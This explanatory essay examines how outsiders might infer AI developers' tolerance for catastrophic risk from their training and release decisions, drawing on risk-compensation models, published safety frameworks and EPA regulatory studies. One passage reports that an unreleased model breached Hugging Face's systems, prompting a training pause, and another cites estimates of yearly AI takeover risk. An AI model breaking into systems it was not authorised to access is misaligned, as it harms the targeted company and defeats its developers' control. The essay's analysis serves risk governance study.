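# Inferring AI developers' risk tolerance from their behavior

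## Why anyone would infer risk tolerance from behavior

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each must decide whether to start a large training run or release a new model. Their own safety policies describe how such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company that goes ahead anyway necessarily accepts some risk. It gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires such a weapon with the system's help.

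A developer's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe, by its own estimate, at which it would still go ahead. Developers rarely publish this figure. Economists cannot observe shoppers' preferences either, so they infer them from what people buy at which prices. Similarly, one could infer the level of risk an AI company must have been willing to accept from the training runs it begins or pauses and the models it releases or holds back.

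In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. One of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have been a cautious company acting on a modest worry or a bold one responding to alarming news, so it is hard to infer its risk tolerance from the pause.

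### What turns on the answer

The question matters most to people who fund or do safety research. Suppose a new technique halves the probability of catastrophe from a model of any given capability. Suppose also that risk is proportional to capability on an invented scale, and that a model at level 20 has a 2% risk without the technique and a 1% risk with it. A developer that builds the most capable model it can at 2% risk will now build one at level 40, so the technique speeds up development without reducing risk. A developer that wanted only a level 20 model will still build that, and the risk will fall to 1%.

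When people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, economists call it "risk compensation". In a classic 1975 claim, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The offset can even exceed the original improvement. If airplanes had stayed as dangerous as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. The offset can also be small, when the person or company cannot take much more risk. For example, a developer that already uses all the computing power it can get may be unable to respond to a safety advance by building a much more capable model.

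Safety research still has some value if a developer holds risk fixed, because society gets the benefits of more capable AI sooner for the same danger. But a funder who wants to reduce the danger would then do better to work on whatever sets the accepted level of risk, such as regulation. Safety research could also increase the danger, because a developer can only hold fixed the risk it believes it is running. If it thinks the new technique halves the risk but the technique does nothing, it builds the level-40 model and runs a 4% risk while believing the risk is 2%.

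### A driver in fog

That last case depends on distinguishing several probabilities that people often confuse. Suppose a woman is driving home through thick fog at 40 miles an hour. She estimates her chance of a serious crash at 10 in 100,000, which is her perceived risk. Unknown to her, a truck has broken down around the next bend. Someone who knew about the truck would put the chance at 100 in 100,000, which is the actual risk. She would have pulled over if her own estimate had been above 20 in 100,000, so that is her risk tolerance. An observer couldn't infer her risk tolerance from her decision to keep driving, because she would have made the same decision if her estimate had been 19 in 100,000.

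Pulling over also carries some risk, because another car might hit her on the shoulder. She puts the chance of that at 4 in 100,000. This is the counterfactual risk, the risk she thinks would remain if she held back. Her added risk is the difference between the two, 10 minus 4, or 6 in 100,000.

A man on a bridge who knows about the truck and sees her pass may decide that she is reckless. But she is fairly careful and badly informed, and he has confused the actual risk with her tolerance for risk. Outsiders can make the same mistake about AI developers. If someone thinks a new model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a company releases it anyway, they can't conclude that the company accepts a 10% risk, because the company may believe the risk is 0.1%.

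A developer's behavior may also depend on how much risk it thinks it adds. If it expects rivals to build equally dangerous systems whatever it does, it may go ahead at a perceived risk it would refuse if it were alone in the field. Its behavior would then suggest a high tolerance for catastrophe, even though its view of other companies explained much of it.

### What developers say they accept

Inference would be unnecessary if developers stated their risk tolerances, as happens in some older industries. Koessler and colleagues give examples of these risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given harm may be. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and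 "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

AI developers mostly publish capability thresholds instead of stating how much risk they would accept. These thresholds describe what a model might be able to do and trigger extra safeguards once it can. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, largely on its own and against many systems with strong defenses. This describes an ability fairly precisely but doesn't include a probability. The threshold would be worded the same way whether OpenAI would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk from such a model with its safeguards in place, or only a one-in-a-million risk.

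There was a good reason for this choice. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds because, in their view, estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle decisions directly. They also warned that a numerical limit may give a company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A published estimate just under a published limit would be weak evidence of what the company believed.

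Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI developers deciding how much risk is acceptable. They define "risk tolerance" as the amount of risk that a society or an individual will withstand, and they argue that no public process has settled it for AI, so the industry has set its own. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power, that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risks. Their objection is to the legitimacy of a developer's tolerance, but if they are right that no public process has set one, the developer's private tolerance governs in practice, which gives outsiders more reason to want to know what it is.

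AI developers have written little about their risk tolerance in their published safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% on one it partially addressed, and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and every other company scored below 10%.

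Most of the companies describe, at least loosely, the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI counts the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe. But no company stated how probable such an outcome would have to be before it stopped, so these descriptions don't show how much risk the companies would accept. For the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach any acceptance criteria to its thresholds, saying they were still exploratory.

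A low score shows that a company has published little, but the company may still have a very low risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, not conduct, and they say that a company with strong internal practices but little documentation would score badly. A company can also do less than its documents promise. xAI had committed to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

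Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the two highest overall scores, have both changed their policies since the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place in time. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic explained that its earlier commitment had concerned the absolute risk from its own models, whereas the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. The new policy also requires reports that quantify the risk from the company's deployed models. These reports could help outsiders estimate perceived risk, but they do not set a limit on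 risk, and the changes that Anthropic (2026) lists up to version 3.3, in May, do not include a numerical limit.

OpenAI came a little closer in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which says that the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model. It also says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it does not say what probability is acceptable. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The 2026 revisions at both companies made substantial changes but did not specify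 an acceptable probability of harm.

Stelling and colleagues observe that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still defines one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. This is the best argument for looking at behavior, though it doesn't show that behavior contains enough information to infer the tolerance.

### Why more data may not help

Suppose a cook wants to know how much flour is in a bowl but can only weigh the two together. The scale reads 1,200 grams, which could be 900 grams of flour in a 300-gram bowl or 800 grams in a 400-gram bowl. Repeating the weighing would give a more precise combined weight, but it wouldn't show how much of that weight is flour. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind could single out one value for it.

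A different kind of measurement, such as weighing the empty bowl, would help the cook, and so would outside knowledge. If bowls of that type always weigh between 200 and 500 grams, for example, the flour must weigh between 700 and 1,000 grams. Those limits are called bounds. They mark the range of values consistent with the data, and sometimes that range is the most anyone can honestly report.

A developer's decisions depend on its risk tolerance and on three things that outsiders mostly cannot see: perceived risk, counterfactual risk and commercial constraints. Perceived risk is hidden because companies seldom publish their full private estimates. Counterfactual risk is hidden because it depends on what the company expects its rivals to do. Commercial constraints, including the money, staff, customers or position that the company expects to lose by waiting, can push it forward or hold it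 back for reasons unrelated to safety. If all three stayed hidden, observing another ten product launches would reveal little more about the developer's risk tolerance.

It is also possible that no fixed tolerance exists to be found. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is open to at least four explanations:

- **Risk target:** the company pushes capability as far as it can while perceived risk stays at or below a fixed level, and the news from Hugging Face took its estimate above that level.
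- **Trade-off rule:** the company has no fixed level but weighs extra capability against extra risk, and two weeks of training seemed a fair price for better safeguards.
- **Capability target:** the company means to reach a set level of capability by a set time whatever the risk, and its schedule had two weeks to spare.
- **Incoherence:** no stable rule accounts for the company's decisions, even after allowing for changes in its beliefs and circumstances, and the same evidence in a quieter month might have produced no pause at all.

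## Writing down the rules a developer might be following

A risk target, a trade-off rule and a capability target can each explain a single pause. But they lead to different decisions when something makes AI safer, and writing each one as a formula shows how. Incoherent behavior can't be written as a formula because it doesn't follow a consistent rule.

The formulas build on a simple model in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, a developer deploys one AI system, which either causes a catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. C stands for capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. Setting C at 0 means building the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe. S stands for the amount of safety work people have done, and P for the probability of survival, meaning that no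 catastrophe happens:

P = exp(-C/S)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the ratio of C to S affects the risk, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When C is half of S, the chance of survival is 61% and the risk is 39%. When C equals S, the risk is 63%.

At low risks, this is almost the same as making risk proportional to capability, as in the earlier example of the level 20 model. The examples below use much higher risks to make the differences between the rules easier to see. The numbers are illustrative. Trammell chose this curve because it keeps the algebra simple, and nobody has shown that AI risk follows it. The examples also assume the developer knows the true values of C and S, so its perceived risk equals the actual risk.

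### The risk target and the capability target

A developer with a risk target picks the largest C that keeps the risk at or below a fixed level, r. Since the risk is 1 - exp(-C/S), the answer is:

C = S × ln(1/(1 - r))

The natural logarithm, ln, reverses exp. If r is 39%, the logarithm comes to about 0.5, so the developer always sets C at half of S. When S doubles, C doubles and the risk doesn't change. In *Accident Models*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (2011) argues that people have a target level of risk of this kind. He writes that if someone gave him a ladder twice as stable, he would climb it twice as high.

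A developer with a capability target sets C at a chosen level, C\*, whatever S is:

C = C\*

Its risk is then 1 - exp(-C\*/S), which falls as S rises. All the benefit of safety work goes into reducing risk, because the developer does not build anything more capable in response.

### The trade-off rule

The trade-off rule takes more work, because it depends on what the developer wants. Trammell gives a catastrophe a value of 0 and gives survival a value of C + k. The constant k is the value of life without the new AI, compared with catastrophe. If k is positive, the developer would rather have no new AI than a catastrophe. The developer maximizes its expected value:

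P × (C + k) = exp(-C/S) × (C + k)

One unit of C is defined as whatever increase in capability adds one unit of value for the developer. Outsiders therefore can't read C off a benchmark or an electricity bill.

Suppose S = 2 and k = 1. If the developer sets C at 0, it survives for certain and gets a value of 1. At C = 1, it has a 61% chance of getting 2, which is worth 1.21 on average. At C = 2, it has a 37% chance of getting 3, which is worth 1.10. So C = 1 is the best of these choices.

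To find the best C in general, differentiate the expected value with respect to C and set the result to zero:

exp(-C/S) - (1/S) × exp(-C/S) × (C + k) = 0

Dividing by exp(-C/S), which is never zero, leaves 1 = (C + k)/S. The developer's choice and its chance of survival are therefore:

C = S - k

P = exp(-(1 - k/S))

A small increase in capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps increasing C until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. If S is less than k, the loss exceeds the gain even at C = 0, so the developer stays there.

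The effect of safety work on risk depends on k:

- **If k is positive,** safety work increases risk. The developer takes no risk until S exceeds k. After that its risk climbs toward 63% as S grows. Trammell considers this the typical case.
- **If k is zero,** safety work has no effect on risk. The developer considers life without the new AI as bad as a catastrophe, and it sets C equal to S, so its risk is always 63%.
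- **If k is negative,** safety work reduces risk. The developer considers life without the new AI worse than a catastrophe and accepts more than 63%. With k = -1, for instance, its risk is 78% when S = 2 and 71% when S = 4.

Safety work can increase risk even when the developer is behaving rationally. Trammell explains this with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If carrots get cheaper, she will probably buy more carrots, but she could buy more potatoes, fewer potatoes or the same number. An AI developer faces a similar tradeoff between capability and survival. After safety work, each extra unit of capability reduces its chance of survival by less. At k = 0, the developer uses all of this benefit to increase capability, and its chance of survival stays the same. When k is positive, it is more willing to substitute capability for survival, so it increases capability further and its chance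 of survival falls.

A trade-off developer with k = 0 behaves exactly like a developer with a risk target of 63%, however much S changes. An observer who saw its risk stay constant for years could conclude that it had a fixed limit, even though it was only weighing benefits against dangers.

The 63% figure comes from the shape of the risk curve. In reply to a reader's comment, Trammell tried a different curve, P = 1 - C²/S, and found that a developer with k = 0 again holds its risk constant, but at 33%. A developer with a true risk target of 63% would stay at 63% under either curve, so a change in how risk grows with capability could distinguish the two developers, though a change in S could not.

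Trammell mistakenly writes that his conclusions also hold for the curve P = S/(C + S). With that curve, the expected value keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k, so the developer would want unlimited capability, and its chance of survival would shrink toward zero.

### One example under all three rules

Suppose three developers each face S = 2. The first follows a trade-off rule with k = 1, the second has a risk target of 39%, and the third has a capability target of C = 1. They all build the same system at the same risk. Then a breakthrough in safety research doubles S to 4.

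| Rule | Choice at S = 2 | Choice at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off rule, k = 1 | C = 1, risk 39% | C = 3, risk 53% |
| Risk target of 39% | C = 1, risk 39% | C = 2, risk 39% |
| Capability target of C = 1 | C = 1, risk 39% | C = 1, risk 22% |

Before the breakthrough, an observer who knew the risk perfectly still couldn't tell the developers apart, and watching each make the same choice ten more times at S = 2 wouldn't help. After the breakthrough, one decision from each is enough to distinguish them. The same research increased the risk from one developer, left another's unchanged and nearly halved the third's.

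To distinguish the risk target from the trade-off rule, the observer needs to know how much safer AI has become, not only that it has become more capable. Suppose a developer moves from C = 1 to C = 2. If S has risen to 4, the move fits the risk target of 39%. If S has risen only to 3, the move fits the trade-off rule with k = 1, and the risk has gone up to 49%.

The result also depends on timing, because in the example the developer chooses C after the safety work is done. If the developer had already built its system and couldn't change it, the breakthrough would cut the risk to 22% under any of the rules. An observer who looked too soon would conclude that all three developers had a capability target. Trammell points out that people usually respond to safety work with a lag, so a researcher who sees no reaction to last month's paper may not have waited long enough. A developer could also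 respond by doing less safety work of its own. Economists call this "crowding out", and it would keep S from reaching 4.

Trammell's model also leaves out time spent at risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), danger builds up every month that an AI model of a given capability is in use. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spends more months at that level, so delay can raise or lower the total risk. If delay raises the risk, a developer with a strict risk target might have a reason to hurry, and a pause would be poor evidence of caution. Trammell's model also has only one developer, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models several firms that divide their resources between speed and safety.

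### When there is a limit on useful capability

So far, we have assumed that developers can increase C as much as they like. In practice, more capability takes more money and computing power, so even a developer that didn't worry about safety would stop somewhere. Trammell represents this with an upper limit on C. A trade-off developer still chooses C = S - k until it reaches the limit, and then it stays there. Any further safety work reduces risk, because the developer can't offset it by increasing C.

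In the example, suppose that no developer can usefully go beyond C = 1. When S rises to 4, the trade-off developer would like C = 3 and the developer with a risk target would like C = 2, but both stay at C = 1. Their risk falls to 22%, the same as for the developer with a capability target, so the three rules now lead to the same result even after the breakthrough.

With a limit of C = 2, the developer with a capability target stays at C = 1, but the other two move to C = 2 at a risk of 39%. The trade-off developer now looks as if it has a risk target, because the limit happens to stop it at its old level of risk.

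A limit also means that safety work can first raise a developer's risk and later lower it. For a trade-off developer with k = 1 and a limit of C = 3, risk rises from zero at S = 1 to 39% at S = 2 and 53% at S = 4, where the developer reaches the limit. Risk then falls to 31% at S = 8 and 17% at S = 16. Trammell sees a similar pattern in aviation. Planes had to become fairly safe before many people would fly in them, but once flying was common, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight. Flying more recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money, so airlines have little to gain from offsetting the improvement.

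Trammell's example of an activity far below its limit is heroin, which many people avoid because it is so dangerous. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people would eventually use it than now drink alcohol, and it would go from killing fewer people than alcohol does to killing more. But he thinks the switch at the limit would be less abrupt than in the simple model. The last bit of benefit usually takes a large increase in capability, and therefore in danger, so a developer would normally stop slightly short of the limit and still respond a little to safety work.

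One reader objected in the comments that AI developers may already be close to their limits. Risk compensation requires what the reader called "meaningful restraint", which means that developers are achieving much less than they could if they weren't worried about safety. The reader didn't see this happening and thought it might never happen. If developers are already going as fast as they can, they can't speed up in response to safety work, so its benefits aren't offset.

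Trammell mostly accepted this as a description of the present. He added a note to his introduction saying it wasn't obvious whether risk compensation mattered much for AI, and he guessed that developers weren't showing much restraint. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. If a system offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk, a developer would have good reason to build far less than it could, and would then respond strongly to safety work.

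OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold looks like the restraint that the reader found missing, but one delayed run doesn't show how far the company was from the limit of what it could build. If a developer is at that limit, its decisions show outsiders only that it would accept at least the risk it perceived. It might have accepted far more if it had been able to build something more capable.

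The reader also argued that safety work could help even if developers became restrained. The most dangerous developer would then be the one that underestimated the risk and pressed ahead while others held back. Much technical safety work, the reader said, gives developers a common picture of how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed the point and replied that concern about risk compensation could be a reason to make sure safety work keeps giving developers this common picture.

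### Stable preferences without a stable level of risk

The trade-off developer in the example has the same preferences throughout (k = 1), yet it accepts a risk of 39% at S = 2 and 53% at S = 4. Its choice also depends on how good life would be without the new AI. If that improves enough to raise k from 1 to 1.5 while S stays at 2, the developer cuts C to 0.5 and its risk falls to 22%. A developer with a risk target or a capability target would stay at C = 1.

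At low risks, the proportional changes can be even larger. With k = 1, the trade-off developer accepts a risk of 1.0% when S = 1.01 and 1.9% when S = 1.02, so a 1% increase in safety work almost doubles the risk it accepts. This extreme result depends on the model's assumptions, especially that, for a given S, each unit of capability has the same effect on the exponent. Still, an observer who saw such a jump might conclude that the developer was incoherent, even though it was following one rule exactly.

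This complicates the idea that a developer has a single risk tolerance. Suppose a developer with k = 1 can either deploy a system with C = 1 or hold back at C = 0. Holding back gives it a value of 1 for certain. Deploying gives it a value of 2 if there is no catastrophe, so it will deploy at any risk up to 50%. For a system with C = 3, success is worth 4, so it will deploy at any risk up to 75%. In general, its risk tolerance is C/(C + k), which depends on the system's C.

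Its tolerance is also higher than the risk it chooses. When S = 2 and it can pick any level of capability, it builds the C = 1 system at a risk of 39%, although it would have accepted 50% rather than not build it. Only a developer with a risk target has the same tolerance for every system. A developer with a capability target would in principle go ahead at any risk, so the 39% or 22% risk it ends up with is not evidence of how much it would accept.

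In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff (1994) argued that people don't accept or reject risks in isolation but choose between courses of action, some of which carry risks. The same driver might take an extra risk to pass a slow car, and on another night delay the trip home until long after the bars had closed. Fischhoff thought no reasonable person would want to live by a rigid level of acceptable risk. He suggested avoiding the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because it makes people forget what they get in return for the risk.

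Wilde's theory is closer to trading risk against benefit than his ladder suggests. He defines the target as the level of risk at which people expect the greatest overall benefit from what they are doing, so the target moves when costs and benefits change. A developer could have a target in this sense and still accept more risk for a more valuable system. To show that a developer had a fixed risk target, an observer would need to see it accept the same level of risk both when safety improved and when the benefits changed.

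A trade-off rule may not describe real developers either. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses when it does. In the model, developers give up some usefulness in return for safety, for example by adopting a safety measure that slows all their work by 20%. Redwood Research thinks the model fits a reasonable developer that is in a hurry because a competitor is close behind. It can also fit a developer that cares less about safety but will make concessions, up to a limit, to employees who care more.

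The model fits badly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer will then choose the measures that satisfy those people at the lowest cost, whether or not the measures reduce the risk much. Its decisions could follow a stable rule, but an observer who compared them only with C and S might not find it.

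Outside pressure could also make a developer appear to have a risk target. Suppose a law forbade the trade-off developer in the example from running a risk above 39%. At S = 4, it would build a system with C = 2 instead of C = 3, as a developer with a risk target of 39% would. The observer would have found the government's limit, but the developer would have accepted more risk. Redwood Research considers a law of this kind unlikely. It expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and it thinks governments that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than argue over the exact percentage.

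## What earlier estimates of accepted risk needed in order to work

Engineers, psychologists and economists have tried since at least 1969 to infer from people's behavior how much risk they accept. They studied the public and government regulators rather than AI companies, but they also saw decisions without seeing the reasons for them. Some of their estimates failed when other researchers checked them and others held up fairly well, mostly because of differences in the data.

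### Reading accepted risk from accident records

Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), assumed that society had found acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology through trial, error and correction. If so, the death rate from an established activity shows roughly how much risk people will accept for its benefits. Regulators could then hold a new technology to the risk people already accept from activities with similar benefits.

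Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* describes how Starr measured the risks and benefits of activities. He measured risk as the expected number of deaths per hour of exposure. For voluntary activities, such as smoking or flying a private plane, he assumed that the benefit was about equal to what the average participant spent. For activities he considered involuntary, such as commercial aviation and electricity generation, he measured the benefit as the activity's contribution to a person's annual income.

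Starr found that people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, worried that others had begun to treat these relationships almost as laws of human behavior. They used a computer to find the best-fitting curves for the original data points. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four points and had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had not assigned it a benefit. The other three (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) gave a power of about 6. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by about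 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones. The two curves also crossed, so they were not separated by a constant factor of 1,000.

Other evidence for the cubic relationship came from miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wages. But mining companies also pay for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, about what a coal miner earned for that work in 1967, and treated the rest as payment for risk, the relationship became roughly linear.

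The benefits were just as hard to estimate. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much smaller the US economy might be without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that a value based on the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries would be about $100, though they didn't argue that either figure was correct. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the reported gap between voluntary and involuntary risks. Someone estimating an AI developer's risk tolerance would similarly have to choose whether to value a new model by the company's revenue from it or by its effect on the whole economy, and the two figures could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

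Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were "excessively sensitive" to the assumptions and the handling of the data. They added that Starr had included proper caveats and had put little weight on the formulas himself.

### Why people may not accept the risks they live with

Even with perfect figures for benefits, the estimates could have been wrong, because accident records show the actual risk and people act on the risk they perceive. To test how much the two can differ, Slovic and colleagues gave college students pairs of causes of death and asked which was more common, and by how much. Strokes killed nearly twice as many people as accidents did, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be about 25 times as common. Anyone who infers tolerance from accident records can therefore mistake people who underestimate a risk for people who accept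 it.

Slovic and colleagues also doubted that choices reliably reflect preferences. In earlier experiments, people tended to choose a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a lower chance of a large prize. But when asked to price the gambles, they tended to put a higher price on the one with the large prize. The result was the same in a Las Vegas casino. An observer who saw only the choices would therefore disagree with one who saw only the prices about which gamble these people preferred.

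Another objection was that people may not have had good alternatives. Someone who buys a dangerous car may have been unable to find a safer one, or unaware that manufacturers could build one. Similarly, outsiders can infer little about a developer's risk tolerance from the release of an AI model unless they know what else the developer could have done, such as waiting three months or giving access only to a few customers.

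The researchers suggested asking people directly. In 1978, the three of them and other colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization. For each of 30 activities and technologies, participants judged the current risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk. They saw little relationship between current risks and benefits, and they generally thought current risks were too high. But they tended to judge higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities. The sample was small and came from a single organization, but its members plainly did not think that trial and error had already produced acceptable risks.

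Surveys can be unreliable too. Slovic and colleagues quote an economist who complained that people's actions had repeatedly contradicted what they told researchers. An AI executive asked to name an acceptable probability of catastrophe would also have good reasons to give a low one.

### Using the regulators' own estimates

*When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) had much better data because it studied the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which estimates the costs and benefits of many of its regulations. In 1985 the EPA announced plans to ban asbestos, which causes cancer, from 39 kinds of product. For 31 of them, it estimated how many cancer cases a ban would prevent and how much it would cost. It decided to ban 21 of these and leave ten on the market.

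A ban on replacement linings for drum brakes would prevent about 136 cancer cases at roughly $100,000 each, in 1989 dollars, and the EPA imposed it. The agency did not ban asbestos diaphragms, since a ban there would cost $2.3 billion and prevent about a fifth of a case, or nearly $11 billion per case. The most that the agency would make society pay to prevent a case must lie between those two figures.

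To find it, the researchers used a probit model, a standard statistical method for explaining yes-or-no decisions. They assumed that the EPA bans a product when:

aM + bC + u > 0

M is the number of cancer cases the ban would prevent, and C is its cost in millions of dollars. The last term, u, covers everything else that influenced the decision, such as politics. The researchers assumed that u was random, with a bell-shaped distribution, and looked for the values of a and b that would make the EPA's actual decisions most likely.

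The estimates were 4.85 for a and -0.099 for b, so each extra cancer case prevented adds 4.85 to the total and each extra million dollars of cost subtracts 0.099. Preventing one case therefore offsets a cost of 4.85/0.099, or about $49 million, with a 95% confidence interval of $36.7 million to $60.6 million. The model correctly predicts 27 of the 31 decisions (87%).

A rule of banning every product for which a ban cost less than $49 million per case would also get 27 right. It would wrongly ban asbestos packing and one type of gasket, which the EPA left on the market at $43 million and $48 million per case, and wrongly allow shingles and automatic transmission parts, which the EPA banned at $77 million and $500 million per case. The EPA's decision on transmission parts is less surprising given that banning them cost only $200,000 in total.

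This method works because the EPA banned some products and allowed others. If it had banned all 31, an observer could have concluded only that it would pay at least $11 billion per case. If it had banned none, the observer would have known only that it wouldn't pay $100,000. Similarly, if an AI developer has released every model it finished, its releases set a minimum for its risk tolerance but no maximum.

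### Official estimates and private beliefs

Van Houtven and Cropper used the EPA's own estimates even where these were probably wrong, because they wanted to capture what the agency knew when it decided. For example, the EPA assumed that the substitutes for asbestos would be harmless. An AI developer would make a similar assumption if it put the counterfactual risk at zero.

The EPA also ignored how long asbestos takes to cause cancer. By one estimate, 80% of the cases would occur in 2025 or later. If the ban had prevented every case after a ten-year delay, and future cases were discounted by 3% a year, the implied value of preventing one would rise from $49 million to $65 million. An observer would then draw a different conclusion about the EPA's preferences from the same decisions.

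Even when a study uses official estimates, the officials may not have believed them. In the EPA's pesticide decisions, the implied value of preventing a cancer case was about $52 million among workers who applied the chemicals and less than $100,000 among consumers who ate traces of them on food. The figure for workers was close to the one for asbestos, but much less precise.

One explanation Van Houtven and Cropper suggest is that regulators didn't trust the figures for consumers. The EPA estimated that macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancer cases a year, but it assumed that the residue stayed at the legal maximum until someone ate the nuts. Most of it disappears before then. Regulators who privately thought the true number was tiny could have allowed the spraying even if they cared a great deal about consumers. Likewise, if an AI company goes ahead after publishing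 a high risk estimate, its managers may care about the risk but think the estimate is far too high.

### A rate of trade-off is not a risk ceiling

The $49 million figure measures the rate at which the EPA traded money against cancer cases, not the highest risk it would allow. The ten asbestos products it left on the market ranged from an expected 0.00003 cancer cases to about one, and a more dangerous product could also have stayed if banning it had cost enough. A figure like this describes a developer with a trade-off rule, and even a more precise estimate of it wouldn't be a risk target.

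Van Houtven and Cropper did look for a ceiling in the pesticide decisions. Their data covered 245 pesticide-crop combinations, 96 of which the EPA had banned. Some observers thought the agency weighed costs only when the risk to each individual was below an acceptable level, and banned the pesticide regardless of cost when the risk was above it. The researchers compared a model of this rule with one in which the EPA always weighed costs. The best-fitting ceilings were a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100 for workers applying the pesticide, 3 in 100,000 for workers mixing it and 2 in 10,000 for consumers.

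The model with ceilings fitted the decisions better, but the improvement fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, with a test statistic of 7.80 against a threshold of 7.82. Van Houtven and Cropper concluded that the ceilings didn't explain the decisions any better than weighing costs and benefits throughout. But a result so close to the threshold is weak evidence against a ceiling. Even with 245 decisions and official risk estimates for many of them, they couldn't settle the question.

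The EPA's rules on toxic air pollution were more informative, because a court changed the law partway through. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to set these standards without considering costs. Its decisions on 40 sources of pollution suggest that it considered them anyway, at about $15 million per cancer case avoided. In 1987, a federal court ruled that the EPA could consider costs only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

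After the ruling, the EPA seems to have ignored costs whenever the most exposed person had a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000. Below that level, it kept weighing costs at the same $15 million per case. The sample was too small to rule out that costs still had some influence above that level, but the change in behavior was large. Fitting a single value to all the decisions after 1987 gave $194 million per case, so if the researchers hadn't known about the ruling, they might have concluded that the EPA had suddenly become much more cautious.

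The values also varied so much between pesticides, asbestos and air pollution that it would be unsafe to apply a figure from one area to another. An AI developer's decisions about biological weapons might likewise be a poor guide to how much risk it accepts from cyberattacks.

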